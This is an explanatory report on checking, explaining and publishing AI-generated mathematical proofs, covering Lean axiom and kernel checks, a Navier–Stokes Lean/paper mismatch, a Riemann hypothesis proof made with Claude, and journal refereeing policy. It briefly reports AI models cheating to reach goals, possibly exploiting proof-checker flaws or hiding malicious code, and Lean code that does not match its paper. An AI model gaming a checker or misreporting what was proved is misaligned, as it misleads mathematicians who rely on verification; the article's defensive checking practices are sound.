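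Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They construct a family of definitions like the one about the smallest n, and prove that no algorithm, even one that could solve the halting problem, can decide in every case whether the definition makes sense. But the theorem is about an infinite family of deliberately awkward cases, and people have no general method for them either. It has little bearing on whether a model, or a mathematician, can correctly translate the statement of one particular conjecture.

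### Looking for hidden assumptions

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so a dishonest or careless author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on the rest of a project. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement with "sorry" in place of the proof.

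Both tricks are easy to detect, because Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on. Most mathematics needs only three axioms. Under the first, two statements are equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third lets them treat equivalent objects as the same, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. If the command prints any other axiom, including the one behind "sorry", the theorem rests on an extra assumption.

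Reservoir's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* shows good practice. It formalises an older and weaker kind of solution to the Navier–Stokes equations. Its developers report that their four theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. They also list what they have not proved, including smoothness and uniqueness. Without that list, a reader who sees "Navier–Stokes" and "machine-checked" together might assume the project had proved these too.

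Definitions take longer to inspect than axioms, because no command can list the wrong ones. A mistake can be several layers down, in a definition that other definitions use. Many people have already used the definitions in Mathlib, the shared library that mathematicians have built for Lean, and would probably have noticed a mistake. But if an AI model wrote new definitions for the proof, someone has to read them all.

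### Running more than one kernel

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs. The usual protection is to run the same proof through kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. In a presentation in June, Lean (2026) listed the official kernel, written in C++, and alternatives written in Rust and in Lean itself. Anyone can submit a kernel to a public arena on Lean's website, which runs all the entries on the same tests. They include kernels in Haskell, C# and TeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset papers. When two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug.

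A second risk comes from the code around the kernel. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so a file that contains a proof can also contain instructions to do something else. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project can spoil the verification or destroy files. The warning matters more now that AI models write the code. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI models "will cheat like crazy" to reach a goal. The remedy is to export the finished proof to a file that contains only logical steps, which a separate checker can read without running any of the author's code.

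### Two proofs of Navier–Stokes

A proof can pass all these tests even if the paper that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues, the team led by Anders Hansen, showed this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, even though the argument it had been given was wrong.

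This happens because an AI model formalises a proof by writing code and revising it in response to Lean's error messages until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process compares the code with the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the model can only succeed by finding a different argument.

In the study they put online on 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code OpenAI published alongside it. They described two mismatches in detail. The first is in a lemma about finding a function whose derivative in a fixed direction is a given function F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses m + 5, which makes its result weaker, because the two arguments add up different infinite series.

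The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions to the same problem must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using a single measure of the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The two arguments use different inequalities, and the resulting bounds are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues therefore concluded that the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper is correct, but said they were not claiming to have found an error in it.

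Neither mismatch looks serious. In the derivative lemma, the paper's argument needs the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid to be finite, and it is. The paper's stronger bound therefore seems to be true, even though the Lean code doesn't prove it. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that differs from the one in the paper, and he doesn't think the mismatch is likely to be fatal.

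OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, which largely concedes the finding. In its repository, OpenAI promises only formalisations of the "results" in the paper, and it could defend that wording as accurate. But most readers would take it to mean that Lean had checked the paper. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and referees will have to read the one in the paper line by line, as they would for any paper without code.

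OpenAI could have looked for the mismatches before it published. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each of the two passages, and it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. A search of all 166 pages would take longer, because they already suspected those passages and then had to confirm the details by hand, which they found very time-consuming. Still, the search would have cost very little compared with the millions OpenAI had spent on finding the proof. The company could also have had a model write the paper from the Lean code, though Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check that translation too.

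### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November, three weeks after the meeting, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had to check it even though it was too long for anyone to read. He supplied a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Studying the library's roughly 250,000 pages at 20 pages a day, 220 days a year, would take about 57 years.

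The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their announcement. The communities could move this fast largely because a formal statement of the hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work for Mathlib, the year before Alpöge and Claude began, so nobody could suspect them of adjusting it to suit the proof.

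Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also explicitly excludes the point 1, because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to return one, as it does for 3 − 5 in the natural numbers.

Verifiers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of further checks. He found that the five main theorems, which include a generalised version of the hypothesis, depend only on the three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according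 to HeadTopics. This is a good way to catch a faulty definition, because the known equivalences would probably fail if Mathlib defined the zeta function incorrectly.

Sutherland then checked the proof itself. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files that hit a computation limit, but accepted them after he raised the limit. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the exported file of 61.5 billion bytes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

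The joint announcement also addressed the worry that Claude might have exploited a flaw in Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This guarantee is strong but depends on a further assumption, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The checks also ran on an exported file, which isolated them from any malicious code in the original.

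The verifiers declared "full confidence" on 21 November. The next day, two further checks with Lean's official kernel were still running, although that kernel had already accepted every file separately. The verifiers could have waited a few days without harm, but since several independent kernels gave the same result, it is very hard to see how the proof could be wrong.

The proof therefore passed the first four steps more thoroughly than most published mathematics has. The last step didn't apply because there was no full paper to compare with the code, but it will apply once people write explanations. A mathematician could misdescribe the argument, and readers might trust the description because Lean accepted the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues had warned in October about this case, an incorrect written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people believe because of its Lean code.

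### DeMillo's objection

The computer scientist Richard DeMillo, whose blog carried the Royal Society's description of the meeting, objects that machine checking cannot replace scrutiny by people. His case dates back to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), written with Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, and he returned to the theme in *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026). The 1979 paper argued that a written proof doesn't by itself make mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, look for simpler versions and use the theorem in their own work. This tends to expose mistakes, and people gain confidence in a theorem that survives. The three were arguing against the formal verification of software, which produces proofs so long and dull that nobody would read, explain or simplify them.

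Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Even after a successful computer check, the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its prize only after a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved.

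People who rely on Lean can reply that human scrutiny has a poor record with long proofs. The referees of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up after years of work. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. They confirmed it after half a year, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* recounts. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that he suspects that even some famous proofs that many people have examined have problems.

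AI has also weakened the clues human readers rely on. Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to write badly too, and would emphasise the wrong things. An AI model's argument looks convincing whether or not it is right, so a referee who skims the paper for warning signs may miss a serious mistake. The kernel's check does not depend on style. The Hindustan Times answers the complaint that one computer is marking another's homework by pointing out that a language model is statistical and sometimes makes things up, whereas the kernel applies fixed rules literally.

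The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether a formal theorem follows from its definitions. No group of referees could check a 250,000-page proof as well as several independent kernels, and DeMillo's social process could not even begin on one. His argument is stronger on everything the kernel does not check. People had to decide that Mathlib's statement was the Riemann hypothesis, and people found OpenAI's mismatch and the problems with Meta's textbooks.

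Checking the Riemann proof was also a social process. Dozens of people recompiled the code, and others had spent years writing competing kernels and looking for faults in them. They scrutinised the statement and the checkers instead of the argument. This can establish that the theorem is true, but DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis also valued activities that require people to understand the proof, such as simplifying it and using its ideas.

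### Gaps in the libraries

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because everything needed to state it was already in Mathlib. But Buzzard told the Stanford symposium that "an awful lot of mathematics" is missing from the formal libraries, because most mathematicians don't formalise anything. The Stanford Daily reported that he thought this made it important to stop AI models from formalising definitions incorrectly. A model that needs a missing definition has to write its own, and the kernel doesn't check whether that definition is right. Someone has to compare it with the standard one, as the Yang–Mills committee did with the definitions in OpenAI's code.

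Volunteers have filled the libraries so far, and the work is slow. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum in 2025 that formalising a one-page textbook proof could take days or even weeks, even when all the necessary concepts were already in the computer. AI models now do this far faster. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, runs to 13 million lines. But Meta's project shows the danger of leaving whole subjects to them. Brian Nugent, who examined its section on algebraic geometry, said that the model had succeeded with exactly the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

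A mistake in a shared library is also worse than a mistake in one paper. Bastounis and colleagues warn that if Mathlib contains a wrong definition, every theorem that uses it may mean something different from what its readers think. So someone has to review new definitions before they go in. Reading all 45,000 of Meta's declarations at ten minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. But most declarations in a library are intermediate steps, which the kernel can check alone, so reviewers could concentrate on the definitions and the main theorems.

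The press accounts of the meeting don't mention any proposal for who should do this. AI companies have the money and a reason to want it done, and Anthropic already pays mathematicians to formalise and write up problems that its models have solved. According to Infobae, Tao complained to *The Observer* that this lets the company choose who writes the paper. The stakes would be higher with a shared library, because a company could choose which subjects to fill in first and have them suit its own models. The academic infrastructure that Commelin and colleagues called for in March would leave those choices to mathematicians, but it would need funding.

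China has begun to organise the work on a larger scale. At Tsinghua University on 11 October, eight institutions launched an alliance named after the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau. They hope to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to develop AI models for mathematics, and formalisation is one of the alliance's main subjects, according to The Indian Express.

The most promising approach is for AI to write most of the code and specialists to take responsibility for the definitions. Mathematicians used this approach with Gauss, a model from the company Math, Inc., to verify the proofs that won Maryna Viazovska her Fields Medal, and they finished in February. But specialists get less recognition for reviewing library definitions than for proving theorems, which may be why so much is still missing from the libraries.

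## Turning a machine's proof into an explanation people can use

Lean users certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but hundreds of specialists were still trying to understand it at the end of November, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The Navier–Stokes proof has been public for longer, and the Hindustan Times reported in November that mathematicians had been trying to follow it since September. They at least know from the Lean code that there is a correct proof to understand.

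The Royal Society's programme included human understanding, but neither the Hindustan Times nor Infobae reports that any speaker proposed a plan for who should explain AI-generated proofs or who should pay for the work. The more concrete ideas come from mathematicians' comments to reporters and from a separate summit at Harvard a week before the meeting.

### Digestion and Tao's test

Mathematicians digest a proof, in Terence Tao's sense, by first finding the main idea, which can be hard to spot among hundreds of pages of routine steps. They can then cut whatever the idea makes unnecessary, work out which known results it resembles or improves on, and teach it to people who didn't work on it.

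Tao's test is that someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions, and the questions are the hard part. A speaker can summarise a proof without understanding it, but an audience member may ask where the argument fails without one of its assumptions, or whether it would also solve a related problem. To answer, the speaker has to know what each part of the proof is for, and a successful check in Lean doesn't provide that knowledge.

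CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by a professor in Tennessee, uses the example of MRI scanners to argue that a proof is worth explaining even after mathematicians know the theorem is true. Patients used to lie still in the machine for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s researchers worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer samples, a technique called compressed sensing. To do this they needed a deep understanding of several areas of mathematics, and knowing only that the relevant theorems were true would have helped them much less.

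In their September letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, the Fields medallists complained that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new methods. Without mathematicians willing to develop them, they wrote, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive". Tao made a stronger criticism at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI posted its 722 papers. According to The Indian Express, he said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics.

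### The Jacobian conjecture

Geordie Williamson gave *The Guardian* two examples of how much AI results can differ in what they teach. Both came from Alpöge in the summer of 2026. Mathematicians quickly understood his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Williamson said it showed they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later Alpöge made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, with no indication of how he had done it.

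The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches the space nearby. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, which is 1 in this example. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether, conversely, a constant non-zero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse.

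The conjecture was plausible because a map with a non-zero determinant never folds or flattens space, so it always sends two points that are close enough together to different places. To refute it, somebody had to find a map with a constant determinant that still sends distant points to the same place. Alpöge found one with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out. The map sends (x, y, z) to three new coordinates:

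f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But anyone can confirm by hand that the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.

This settled the conjecture in three dimensions, and adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged settles it in every higher dimension too. But the counterexample didn't explain why such a map exists. Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* how other mathematicians supplied the explanation within days. Alpöge announced the map on 19 July. Gallagher had a recipe for infinitely many more on 20 July, Tao posted an exposition on 21 July, and Speyer published a geometric explanation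 on 23 July.

Speyer's main idea uses tangent lines, the lines that just touch a curve. Two tangent lines of a parabola pass through any point outside it. A map that sends each choice of tangent line and position along it to the corresponding point of the plane reaches each of those outside points twice, so it has no inverse. The difficulty is that the map's determinant is zero on the parabola, where the two tangent lines merge into one and the map folds.

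Alpöge's map uses a different curve, with three tangent lines through a typical point, which is why three points can end up in the same place. It also adds a third variable and rescales the coordinates so that the factor causing the zero cancels. As a result, the map has no fold, and points that would have merged there go to infinity instead. Gao calls this a loophole that the conjecture's assumption never excluded, since the determinant describes what happens near each point and doesn't limit how far away points can go.

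Gao's history suggests what mathematicians had got wrong, which Williamson doesn't explain in the remarks *The Guardian* published. Much of the earlier work proved the conjecture in special cases, such as maps of degree at most 2, or reduced it to simpler-looking forms. Pinchuk had already found a map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place even though its determinant, which varies, is never zero. In hindsight, his example was a warning that a map can be invertible near every point without being invertible overall.

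The rest of the digestion followed over the next three months. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the simple polynomial x + x²y, extends it to x + x²y + x³z, and looks for a counterexample with that as its third coordinate. This leads to essentially Alpöge's map, by a route that a person could have taken without AI. Mathematicians had also shown that several other conjectures are equivalent to Keller's. In *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, De Bondt (2026) used the counterexample to derive one for one of these conjectures. Gao generalised Speyer's idea from curves in the plane to surfaces in higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case of Keller's conjecture remains open.

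### Twelve matrices without a method

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows (+ + + +), (+ − + −), (+ + − −) and (+ − − +) form one of order 4, where the order is the number of rows. Beyond orders 1 and 2, the order must be a multiple of 4, and mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest multiple of 4 without a known example.

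On 12 August 2026 Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced Hadamard matrices for all twelve open orders below 2000. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) describes the announcement as one long string of signs and a short program to assemble it into matrices, with nothing about how the three had found them. Checking the matrices is easy. At order 668, a computer compares 222,778 pairs of rows and confirms that each pair agrees in 334 places. But a mathematician who reads the signs learns nothing about how to find more of these matrices.

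Williamson had worked on this problem himself. Earlier in 2026, he, Yacobi and Zinn-Justin had used a neural network similar to a language model to guide a search for Hadamard matrices, and reached order 252. A method that works at order 668 would have been more useful to researchers like them than the matrix itself.

Egan and colleagues recovered part of it by studying the matrices. They found that all twelve share a known design, which builds most of the grid from four smaller blocks. In nine of the matrices, each row of a block is the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole block. At order 892, further symmetries reduce the search for a matrix with 795,664 entries to 300 choices of sign. At five of the orders, the signs are also far more evenly balanced, in a technical sense, than in a typical solution. The researchers estimate that at most one in 2⁵⁷ comparable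 solutions would be so balanced, which suggests that the search was limited to such cases from the start.

Egan and colleagues found no trace of either shortcut at order 668. As far as anyone can tell, 664 signs could be chosen freely in that search, and outsiders still don't know how it succeeded. Egan and colleagues also constructed matrices at sixteen more orders and listed the 95 orders up to 10,000 that remain open, starting with 2396.

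So Williamson's contrast fits the announcements better than it fits what mathematicians had learned by October. Other people also explained the Jacobian map, but their job was easier because the map's formulas fit on three lines and contain the reason it works. A successful search may leave few clues in its result. To help people learn from such a result, a company has to publish the search method along with the answer.

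Gao started from a finished answer, as did Egan and colleagues, and both cases led to new constructions and lists of open problems. This is some evidence against one objection to digestion as a job for mathematicians, which is that people who struggle with a problem usually come back with new questions, and might not if they get the answer from AI. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, told the Hindustan Times that airdropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. The two cases are favourable examples, though, since the objects were small enough to examine piece by piece.

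### Long proofs and AI explanations

Long proofs are harder to understand because the main idea may be anywhere in the text. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told *The Guardian* that the AI-generated proofs she has seen are inelegant and make their ideas hard to find. VietNamNet reports that she wants people to make these proofs understandable, because mathematicians care about why a statement is true as well as the proof itself. People often spend months polishing a proof to bring out its central idea. AI companies train their models to find answers, and this training does little to reward such polishing.

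That complaint is about how companies have trained and used the models so far, and companies could ask for explanations instead. The Jacobian counterexample is some evidence that this can work. On 20 July, a day after Alpöge's announcement, Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation that he too had found using AI, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). He started with a many-to-one map between two curved spaces and cut pieces away from both. If both remaining spaces are ordinary three-dimensional space, the map between them is a counterexample.

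It was clear why this holds on one side, but the other side prompted a lot of discussion online, and *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* later gave an exact criterion for when it works. AI had found a good picture almost at once, but people still had to work out why one part of it was right. Gao divided the labour differently. He credits himself with the main idea, says Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and writing, and used OpenAI's Codex to review and verify the work.

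These are individual cases in which experts were already closely studying a short counterexample. They don't establish that a model could find the main idea in a proof thousands of pages long. AI explanations also need checking, because Tao's warning to Live Science about convincing style applies to them as much as to proofs, and Lean can't verify that an explanation gives the right idea.

At Stanford, Tao added that success depends on whether people come to think more clearly about mathematics, so AI would not pass his test just by answering questions after a talk, which a chatbot could already do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same symposium that people might be able to outsource thinking within a few years but would still have to understand for themselves, The Stanford Daily reported. On that view, AI can be a good teacher, and the test is whether one of its students could give the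 talk.

### Hundreds of people on one proof

Jon Keating wondered in his interview with *The Guardian* whether mathematics would come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to understand a result. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had similarly written in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this needn't be a defect. He cited the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, as a precedent. Mathematicians produced that proof over decades, and none of them can fully absorb its thousands of pages alone.

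Formalisation would make it easier to divide the work. Lean breaks a proof into small statements and checks each one, so a team can study its own part and take the rest as proved. If 300 people shared the Riemann proof at 20 pages a day, each would finish in about two months. Putting together what they learned would be harder. Physicists can combine their work into a single measurement without any of them understanding the whole detector, but mathematicians who each understood 800 pages would still need somebody to see how the parts fit together before anyone could give Tao's talk. If a model has divided the proof in a way that doesn't match the ideas in it, the teams may have to reorganise it before sharing it out.

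There also aren't enough mathematicians to do this often. Assigning a hundred people to each of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release would take 37,200 people, more than four times the number who had signed the Fields medallists' letter by then. Large teams make sense for the Riemann hypothesis and perhaps a few other proofs. For most results, a handful of specialists with AI help is more realistic, and the Jacobian case suggests that this can be enough.

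A large collaboration would need a shared record of which parts people have understood, a place to publish partial explanations, and rewards for those who contribute one piece. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends most of this. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met there on 22 and 23 October and called for large collaborations with shared resources, new ways to organise knowledge and track progress, and credit for taking part. They also called for curated repositories and publication formats that allow exposition and interactive work. The recommendations leave open who should run such a project or decide which proofs deserve one.

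Many of the problems Duminil-Copin had been working on were solved all at once in October, and he sees a chance for mathematicians to go back to sharing knowledge with other scientists, teachers and the public. These readers need a different explanation from the one specialists need, so each proof needs more than one write-up.

### Who chooses the authors

Tao's complaint about Anthropic's paid write-ups was that the company chooses who writes the paper. Infobae gives no reply from Anthropic.

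There is a good case for paying specialists to explain a company's proof. They are unlikely to spend months on it for free, particularly if their next job depends on proving their own theorems. CNA's commentary points out that mathematicians have come to give more prestige to a proof than to understanding it, and Tao spoke at Stanford of an "incentive gap".

But whoever writes the first readable account decides what to present as the main idea and how much of it to trace to earlier work. A company would presumably prefer to hear that its model had produced a new idea, and an author who hopes for more paid work may lean that way without noticing. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills manuscript were unpaid, and they said publicly that it didn't properly credit earlier work. But OpenAI had chosen them too, so not paying people for this work doesn't fully answer Tao.

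His objection matters less once a proof is public, because anyone can then write a competing account. Nobody needed Anthropic's permission to explain the Jacobian counterexample, and readers had several explanations within weeks. The objection matters more when the company's chosen author sees the proof first or gets details of the method that others don't. Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by releasing everything to everyone at the same time and paying for write-ups through an independent body. It has promised money to the Simons Foundation's fund, which could do this if the foundation chose the authors.

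## Refereeing and publishing AI-generated proofs

The Royal Society's programme included publishing, but the Hindustan Times and Infobae did not report any speaker proposing new rules for journals or new places to publish. Editors already had two sets of rules for AI-generated proofs available to them before the meeting.

The London Mathematical Society (LMS)'s *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a policy for authors, referees and editors at LMS journals. Sixteen researchers wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) after a conference in Leiden and published it on 2 June 2026. The Declaration is not binding, but the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and about 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026).

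### The burden on referees

If journals treated the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release like ordinary submissions, and two referees spent 40 hours each on every paper, the refereeing would take 722 × 2 × 40 = 57,760 hours. At 1,650 working hours a year, that is about 35 years of full-time work for one person. The 40 hours is a guess, and probably a low one for papers of more than 100 pages. Referees are usually unpaid and do this work alongside their own research.

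Even deciding what to read takes a while. OpenAI's list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the papers in number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant. If editors in every field kept the same share, about 168 papers would remain, and refereeing them would take a little over eight years. This estimate extrapolates from one person's view of one subject, but to referee all the papers in the same time, referees would have to work four times as fast.

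Computer scientists already have this problem with ordinary submissions. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the committee that chose papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. He suggests that such papers may explain the increase. The figures are consistent with this, since a 50% excess means that a third of all submissions were unexpected, and 12 of 42 is 29%.

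Six of the 12 submissions were bad enough for Kretschmer to dismiss without consulting anyone else. The other six were harder to spot. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission. They were testing whether AI-generated papers could get past referees, and they planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

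### Whether to consider the paper at all

The London Mathematical Society (LMS) lets authors use AI to generate ideas and construct proofs if they declare this use, check the article before submitting it and take full responsibility for its content. The editor and the LMS have the final say on whether a particular use is acceptable. The Leiden Declaration also would not reject a proof just because AI found it, and it makes the human authors solely responsible for the correctness of the arguments.

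That may be difficult for a proof nobody understands. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the traditional norm that authors understand their argument and have verified it themselves. It points out that people can now prompt an AI model to produce arguments they can neither understand nor verify. The LMS policy doesn't specify whether a successful check in Lean would count as the author's own check. An editor could reasonably accept the Lean check as evidence that the theorem is true and still want an author who can explain the proof.

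One London Mathematical Society journal, the *Proceedings*, has a stricter rule for famous open problems, because they attract many flawed proofs. The society considers a claimed solution only if the argument is "exceptionally clear, complete and precise". Authors have to convince the journal, which has no duty to find their mistakes.

Many of the October papers would probably fail refereeing because they are unclear. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten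 of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he read did a better job of citing other people's work, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported.

Putting the burden on authors makes particular sense when a company has produced the paper. OpenAI could afford to have people edit its paper on the zeta function for readability, and it could do the same for any other paper it submits to a journal. But requiring clarity won't limit the number of submissions for ever. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Such a model could presumably write clearly too, so editors would have to choose mainly by importance.

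### What authors should disclose

LMS authors must name the AI tool and describe what it contributed, even if they used it only to improve the language. The Leiden Declaration recommends that each paper list tools and computing resources, including proof assistants such as Lean, in a separate section. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer, one of the largest publishers of mathematics, has told the editors of at least one journal that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

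SODA had a disclosure requirement that Kretschmer thought looked sensible, but it was vague and had so many gaps that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it wasted referees' time and rarely faced any penalty, and few of the honest authors gave enough detail to help anyone. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, though many of his colleagues oppose this.

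De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, suggests that authors identify the model they used, the theorems or sections it worked on, and whether it explored ideas, proved results or reviewed the text. He also suggests they disclose any money or early access from an AI company, and say so if they used no AI. Some authors he contacted refuse to name the model they used.

Journals could turn this advice into a form with specific questions, which would be harder to evade than a request for a general statement. One useful question would be whether at least one author has read and checked every proof. People could lie, but the SODA authors who never read their own paper would have had to lie explicitly, and an editor could then have rejected the paper for the lie alone.

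### How many papers disclose AI use

By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). That figure depends heavily on which papers are included and what counts as a contribution.

De Bie checked by hand for statements about AI in all 152 classical analysis and representation theory papers that appeared on the preprint server arXiv between 14 and 18 September. In 53 papers (35%), the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics. In another eight, they mentioned it only for language, typesetting or figures, and in six they said they had used none. The remaining 85 papers (56%) had no statement about AI.

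In De Bie's sample, 40% of the papers disclosed some use of AI. Quanta's figure two months later is higher, but the difference may not reflect growth. De Bie's sample covers one week and two fields, and chance alone could shift his figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. Quanta's figure may also cover other fields or other kinds of use.

Both figures probably understate how many mathematicians use AI, because a paper without a statement may still have relied on it. De Bie wrote to all 152 papers' authors, and several of the 33 who had replied promised to add a statement. But a paper that discloses AI use doesn't necessarily contain an AI-generated proof, since the model may have supplied one lemma or checked an argument that a person had found.

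### Whether to demand a formalisation

An editor who asks for a formalisation moves much of the checking from the referees to the people who submitted the proof. The Leiden Declaration asks authors for formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate". It suggests that mathematical organisations might insist on them in suitable cases, or require a human description of any central argument that an automated tool found.

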